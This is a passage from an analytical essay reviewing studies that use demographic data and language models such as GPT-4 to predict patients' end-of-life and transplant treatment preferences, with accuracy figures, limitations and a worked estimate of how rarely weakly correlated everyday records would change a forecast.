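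Starke and colleagues built three models. One used only demographics, another used data that a hospital would probably have, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did. This doesn't show that a preference model transfers across domains, because even the model that used only demographics did better than the partners. Earp and colleagues describe the work as a preliminary prototype similar to a P4, but it didn't use a language model, private messages or purchase records.

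In the cancer study, GPT-4 was right 53% of the time after seeing five of a patient's choices, barely better than a coin toss, and 64% after ten. In the kidney study, it was right 75.5% of the time after seeing just one. Much of that accuracy may come from preferences that nearly all patients share, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer, but the study didn't measure how much because it never tested predictions made without earlier choices. Seeing five choices instead of one raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. The researchers also generated the kidney patients' answers from a statistical model in which each patient has fixed weights, which made them easier to predict than real patients in one respect.

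*Who Gets the Kidney?* used real people's judgments and got a less encouraging result. Twenty examples of a person's decisions barely improved the language models' predictions for that person, although the examples contained enough information for better predictions. A small neural network fitted separately to each person on the same examples correctly predicted 82.4% of decisions, or 76.1% when people could also say they were undecided.

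*Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* is closer to how a P4 would work, because its language model used short written accounts of patients' values to generate advice for their surrogates. Three experts rated how well the advice reflected those values, giving it an average of 3.58 out of 5. The patients were simulated, so the advice could not be compared with real choices.

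None of these studies predicted treatment choices from a person's non-medical records alone. Starke and colleagues' simplest model came closest, but it used only demographics, so it is a baseline. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

As with the $2,000 deductible, a real link between everyday records and treatment preferences might still change few decisions. Suppose that 70% of people with S's characteristics would refuse tube feeding, so the population predictor forecasts that she would refuse. Suppose also that S's records correlate at 0.2 with her attitude to tube feeding, about the correlation that digital twins achieved on new survey questions. If records and attitudes both follow a bell curve, adding the records would reverse the forecast only for people whose records are more than 2.6 standard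 deviations from the average in the direction of accepting, or about 1 person in 230. With a correlation of 0.4, it would reverse the forecast for about 1 in 10.
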